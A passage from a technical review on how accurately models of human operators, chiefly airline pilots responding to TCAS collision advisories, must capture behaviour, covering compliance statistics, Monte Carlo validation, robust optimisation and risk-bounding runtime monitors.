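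new margin = margin needed in the latest runs + κ × |new margin − old margin|.

The constant κ is an upper limit on how strongly a change in the margin can affect other people's behaviour, and it must be below 1. Suppose a car keeps a margin of 2 metres for errors in predicting a pedestrian's path, the latest runs show that 1 metre would have been enough, and κ is 0.5. The new margin is 1.33 metres, which is the 1 metre needed in those runs plus an allowance of 0.33 metres (κ times the reduction of 0.67 metres). Cutting the margin straight to 1 metre would ignore the chance that pedestrians behave differently when the car passes closer.

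In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the method kept the pedestrian's path within the predicted region in about 90% of runs or more, as intended. With a single calibration, the share fell almost to zero. Recalibrating without the allowance also brought it close to zero in the early rounds, but it later recovered. Each round's guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, here 95%, because the recorded runs could be misleading. It also requires the engineer to start with a margin they know is safe. Cherenson and Panagou extend the same idea to teams of robots, where an engineer might require at least four out of five robots to stay within their error limits.

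A guarantee for each round suits flight testing better than one for the long-run average, because a test pilot may fly a dangerous manoeuvre only a few times. But that guarantee depends on κ, and nobody has measured such a constant for pilots. It may not exist, because a pilot may abort at one alert and ignore the next after too many false alarms, so a small change in the threshold can cause a large change in behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also used 1,000 runs per round to calibrate the car's margin. Engineers could collect that many flights only with simulated pilots, and the guarantee would then cover real pilots only if they reacted as the simulated ones do.

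## How accurate a model of the operator must be

Simulated pilots can stand in for real ones only if the two behave alike. Researchers can check this for airline pilots using radar recordings. Pilots' compliance with collision advisories varies so much between situations that a model with the correct average compliance rate can still give the wrong estimate of risk.

### How often pilots follow an advisory

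When TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the aircraft's transponder reports it to radars on the ground. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) uses these reports to study 80,955 encounters around large US airports between 2008 and 2016. In each encounter, the first advisory was to climb or descend, normally at 1,500 feet per minute. The study counts a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. By this measure, pilots complied 56% of the time.

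Londner and Moss then fitted a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows running to each variable from the variables its probability directly depends on. Compliance depended on five things: whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's climb or descent, whether the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways with the other aircraft beside it, whether the advisory was to climb or descend, the distance between the aircraft, and the vertical speed. Reversals and parallel approaches had the strongest influence.

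| Situation | Share of encounters | Pilots who complied |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 100% | 56% |
| Not a parallel approach | 68% | 62% |
| Parallel approach | 32% | 45% |
| Advisory reverses the climb or descent | 35% | 29% |
| Reversal during a parallel approach | 16% | 7% |

During a parallel approach, a climb usually means abandoning the landing, and the pilot can often see that the other aircraft is heading for its own runway. Londner and Moss also cite an earlier finding that 51% of US advisories go to aircraft already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

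The 56% probably overstates how often pilots react. An aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute counts as complying with a descend advisory even if the pilot ignores it. This may explain the estimated compliance rate of 99.98% for one common group of descend advisories, given to aircraft already descending on a parallel approach.

Other measures give different figures. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites a study of 1,176 European advisories. Pilots failed to respond or moved the wrong way in 10% of cases, and in 27% of those where the advisory was to climb or descend. A survey of 3,800 pilots suggested that they do not follow about 11% of advisories. A designer could therefore find support for a non-compliance rate between about 10% and 44%.

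The same paper cites more precise timings, recorded on board aircraft during 79 advisories. The average delay was close to five seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. The random-delay model of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer has the same average but a standard deviation of 5.5 seconds, so it seems to exaggerate how much the timing varies. However, 79 advisories are too few to show how often very slow responses occur.

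### Why the right average can give the wrong risk

To test whether these differences matter, Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters, including many that would end in a near mid-air collision if nobody acted. One simulated pilot complied 66% of the time in every kind of encounter. The other complied at the rate recorded for each kind, which also averaged 66%. They compared the *risk ratio*, the chance of a near collision with TCAS divided by the chance without it. The risk ratio was higher with encounter-specific rates, by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did.

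The reason is that simulated pilots complied less often in the encounters where compliance would have helped most. Suppose that there are two equally common kinds of encounter. In a dangerous encounter, complying cuts the chance of a near collision from 50% to 10%, but only 40% of pilots comply. In a mild one, complying cuts the chance from 10% to zero, and 80% comply. The remaining risk is 34% in the dangerous encounters and 2% in the mild ones, an average of 18%. If 60% of pilots complied in both, the average would be 15%. More generally, if r is the probability of complying and b is the reduction in risk from complying,

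average reduction in risk = average r × average b + covariance of r and b.

A flat compliance rate understates the risk here because it leaves out the negative covariance between how often pilots comply and how much compliance matters. If pilots complied more often when it mattered most, the covariance would be positive and a flat rate would overstate the risk.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the simulated encounters where compliance helped most, the aircraft were typically flying level and head-on. The low compliance rates used for those encounters came partly from recordings of aircraft on parallel tracks, whose pilots could probably see each other. A pilot facing a head-on collision might comply more often. In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot saw the other aircraft, but the radar data do not record this.

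Even with five variables, the Bayesian network is poor at predicting whether an individual pilot will comply. Always predicting a 56% chance of compliance gives a root-mean-square error of 0.50, with compliance scored as 1 and non-compliance as 0. The network reduced this only to 0.39.

A designer may not need to predict individuals, however. Suppose that a climb would cut the risk from 50% to 5% and a descent would cut it from 50% to 10%. With equal compliance, the climb is better. But outside parallel approaches, pilots complied with 58% of climb advisories and 69% of descend advisories. The remaining risk is then

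- climb: 0.58 × 5% + 0.42 × 50% = 23.9%
- descend: 0.69 × 10% + 0.31 × 50% = 22.4%

so the descent is slightly better. The choice depends only on whether pilots follow descents more than 1.125 times as often as climbs. A model that got both rates wrong by the same proportion would still lead to the right advice, while one with a perfect average and no difference between climbs and descents would not.

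### Varying the pilots and the sensors

Regulators and developers usually test collision avoidance systems by simulating each encounter once, with pilots who respond exactly on schedule. They then repeat the simulation with one pilot who never responds, and combine the results:

risk = R × (risk if both pilots respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one does not),

where R is the assumed response rate. This formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds.

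The omission can make the estimated risk far too low. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* reports simulations of aircraft on straight paths that would nearly collide if neither pilot acted. When both pilots responded to TCAS, there were practically no near collisions. When only one responded, about one encounter in 210 led to a near collision. With R = 90%, the formula gives a risk of about 0.05%. But if each pilot independently ignores the advice 10% of the time, both will ignore it in 1% of encounters, so the true risk is at least 20 times as high.

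The Dutch study instead used *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats each encounter many times with different random draws. It ran each encounter 20 times, using four sets of 50,000 encounters that would have led to a near collision. The sets ranged from straight flight to combinations of turns and changing vertical speeds. The ranges in the table cover all four sets and both TCAS and its successor for airliners, ACAS Xa.

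| Simulated pilots | Encounters that still ended in a near collision |
|---|---|
| Always respond, exactly on schedule | 0–0.4% |
| 90% follow the first advisory, and most of the rest follow a later one | 0.1–0.9% |
| 90% follow the first advisory, and the rest never respond | 1.0–2.1% |

Pilots in the last two rows follow the first advisory equally often. The difference in risk comes mainly from what they do after ignoring it, which researchers have measured much less. The European recordings suggest that compliance improves with later advisories, so the last row's assumption of stubborn pilots may be too pessimistic.

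The pilot model had a far larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. With pilots who always responded on schedule, ACAS Xa had 11 to 13% fewer near collisions than TCAS in encounters with changing vertical speeds. In every set of encounters except straight flight, varying the timing and strength of the responses raised near collisions by 13 to 30% with TCAS and by 34 to 600% with ACAS Xa, although some of the ACAS Xa rates had been very low. ACAS Xa still performed better than TCAS with these varied responses, except in the most complicated set. Its sensitivity to the pilot model is surprising because its designers optimised it for random delays.

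Pilot behaviour also interacts with sensor errors. The usual tests simulate perfect altimeters and add a random error to the final separation. Real altimeter errors occur earlier and can change the advice. In one simulated encounter where one pilot did not respond, the other was told to level off and climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. With slightly different sensor errors, the same pilot was told to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart.

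In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve compares the two ways of handling altimeter errors. Except in straight flight, Monte Carlo estimates of near collisions were higher than the usual estimates, by 6 to 8% for TCAS and 10 to 63% for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests that developers may have made ACAS Xa less robust by tuning it with the usual method.

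Stroeve also describes an encounter in which a slow pilot was more dangerous than an unresponsive one. Two descending aircraft both had ACAS Xa, which told the first pilot to keep descending and the second to level off. If the second pilot did nothing, ACAS Xa told the first pilot to climb instead, and the aircraft passed 450 feet apart. If the second pilot levelled off late, the second aircraft got in the way of the first one's climb, and they nearly collided. Testing with an unresponsive pilot therefore doesn't always cover the worst case.

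These simulations compare assumptions and do not estimate the accident rate. The researchers generated encounters from simple ranges of speeds and turns, without weighting them by how often they occur in real airspace, and they chose the 90% response rate. Still, validating with only one kind of pilot could easily miss a weakness larger than the improvement being measured.

### Optimising for several models at once

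Errors in a model don't always do much harm. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examines what happens when an optimised system meets aircraft that behave differently from those in its model. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (2011), Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimised a system for aircraft whose random vertical accelerations had a standard deviation of 8 feet per second squared, then varied the true figure between 0 and 15. Performance was close to its best when the model was right and declined gradually on either side. The system still did better than TCAS over almost the whole range.

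They also tried *robust dynamic programming*, which optimises for several models together. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the possible transition probabilities, the cost of advisory a in state s becomes

J_k(s, a) = max_i [C(s, a) + Σ T_i(s, a, s′) × min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)].

This is the earlier recursion for a random pilot, except that it uses whichever model gives the highest cost. It is more cautious than relying on one model, but less cautious than a worst-case game, because each model still weights events by their probability. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used three models, with accelerations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. The table shows results on encounters from a much more realistic model based on recorded radar data.

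| System | Penalty for an alert | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | – | 113 | 92.9% |
| Optimised for one model | 0.01 | 9 | 93.2% |
| Optimised for three models | 0.01 | 3 | 96.3% |
| Optimised for three models | 0.10 | 29 | 83.1% |

With the same penalty, optimising for three models cut near collisions by two thirds and added alerts in about 3% of encounters. If anything, the comparison favours the single-model system, because its figure comes from the best of the acceleration settings that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried.

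These tests varied how the aircraft moved but not how the pilot responded. When Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer varied the pilot's response, near collisions more than doubled for the system designed around a fixed delay. A system can therefore tolerate large errors in one part of its model but be sensitive to errors in another. The same calculation could include several models of the pilot, for example one of a pilot who responds to most reversals and one of a pilot who responds to few.

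### Monitors that use the highest plausible risk

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to monitors. A *hidden Markov model* describes a system that moves randomly between states, which the monitor can observe only through imperfect sensors. The paper gives each move an interval of probabilities instead of a single one. The monitor calculates the risk of a violation for every model that fits the intervals and reports the highest risk.

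For example, suppose the chance of a violation is 5% if the operator responds and 50% otherwise, and the probability of a response is between 60% and 80%. The risk is then between 14% and 23%, and the monitor reports 23%. If the true probabilities lie within their intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that has the same sensors and uses the exact probabilities.

The intervals start almost as wide as possible and narrow as simulated runs accumulate. If an interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and starts with the weight of 10 observations, then 30 responses in 40 trials change its ends to

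(10 × 0.01 + 30) / (10 + 40) = 0.60 and (10 × 0.99 + 30) / (10 + 40) = 0.80.

The intervals stay wide for states that the system rarely visits, so the monitor is cautious about those states. To save data, the method also samples more from situations where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart.

The researchers tested this on simulated problems, including an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway and one robot avoiding another. No human operators took part. In one version of the robot problem, a monitor with single estimated probabilities reported too low a risk in almost half of the cases. The interval monitor almost never reported too low a risk, and it raised few extra false alarms. It needed about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with about 2 for the simpler monitor. On the largest problem, learning did not finish within 12 hours.

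These intervals may not be cautious enough for modelling a human operator. They are certain to close in on the true probabilities only with unlimited data, and with less data they can be too narrow. With 300 responses in 400 trials, the interval in the example would run from 0.73 to 0.76, although the true rate could easily be 0.72 or 0.78 given sampling error alone. An engineer who wants a statistical guarantee needs wider intervals.

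The model must also include the right variables. When Skurka and colleagues hid some variables from the learner in a simulated board game, the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Models of people nearly always lack important variables. For example, suppose pilots comply 90% of the time when they cannot see the other aircraft and 30% when they can. A model that omits whether they can see it could produce a narrow interval around the average of 60%, which contains neither rate.

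### Widening predictions when a person stops fitting the model

A machine can sometimes notice that its model is missing something, because the person keeps doing things that the model considers unlikely. Fisac and colleagues used this in 2018, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, to help a small drone avoid a person on foot. Their model scores each possible movement u by how well it serves the person's presumed goal, and assumes

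P(u | x, β) ∝ exp(β × score of u in state x).

When β is large, the person almost always takes the best route, and when it is zero, every movement is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model fits this person at this moment, whereas other researchers had usually treated it as a fixed measure of how rational people are. They update the probabilities of its possible values by Bayes' rule. If the person steps around a spill that the drone's model does not include, the estimate of β falls and the predicted region widens, so the drone stays farther away. Once the person behaves as predicted again, the region shrinks.

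Suppose that when the model fits well, a person goes straight ahead with probability 80% and to each side with probability 10%, and when it fits poorly, all three directions are equally likely. The drone initially gives a good fit a probability of 90%, so it predicts a step to the left with probability 12%. After three steps to the left, the probability of a good fit has dropped to 20%, and the predicted probability of another step to the left is 29%. The drone no longer relies on the person going straight, even though its model does not explain why the person is moving left.

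Tian, Sun and colleagues later extended this to drivers who respond to a robot car. Their method estimates how well a model of that interaction fits the driver, and uses this to decide which movements a worst-case safety check must cover. The car can ignore many unlikely movements when the driver fits the model, but the check covers more of them when the driver doesn't. Belief-space filters similarly reduce the set of movements to check, but they choose between known types of person, while a confidence-aware method can respond to behaviour that fits none of its explanations.

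Both approaches need time to detect that the model fits the operator poorly. A walking person gives new evidence many times a second, but a pilot may receive one advisory in several years and have only seconds to respond. If the first surprising action is also the dangerous one, the prediction widens too late. A lack of surprises is also weak evidence that the model fits, because ten minutes of following the road shows almost nothing about how a driver will react to an alarm.

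### When a simpler assumption is safer

Whether a fixed model of the operator is safe depends on which behaviour it assumes. Auto GCAS allows for a pilot who does nothing, so any sensible action by the pilot improves the outcome. TCAS assumes that the pilot complies on schedule, so a slower response makes the outcome worse than predicted. The random-delay model is crude, but it made collision avoidance more robust because it includes pilots who respond late.

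How accurate a random model must be depends on how much the design relies on the operator. Suppose a danger leads to an accident half the time if nobody responds and never if somebody does. If r is the probability of a timely response, the risk of an accident when the response is left to the operator is 0.5 × (1 − r). A designer who can tolerate a risk of 20% needs r to be at least 60%, which a modest set of records could confirm. If the designer can tolerate only 1%, r must be at least 98%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 149 timely responses in that kind of situation without a failure. Few designers have such data, and the recorded compliance rates for airline pilots are far below 98%. If a computer can take over, it is safer to assume that the operator will not respond.

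A worst-case model must also include harmful responses, such as Stroeve's late levelling-off or a descent when the advice was to climb. A system that can only warn would have no useful advice left if it planned for every such response. For such a system, a random model with deliberately low compliance rates is more useful, provided the rates differ between situations where pilots are known to behave differently.

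Reactive models justify the extra data they need when the operator's reaction is large and well recorded, as it is for pilots' responses to advisories that reverse a climb or descent. Lee and Wolpert's model of strategic pilots could suggest other reactions to look for, but its parameters do not come from recorded behaviour. If nobody has measured a reaction, such as how much a false alarm reduces compliance with the next alert, a designer can leave it out of the monitor's forecast and still test the monitor with simulated operators who react that way. If the monitor fails badly in these tests, the designer knows which behaviour to measure before relying on the monitor.
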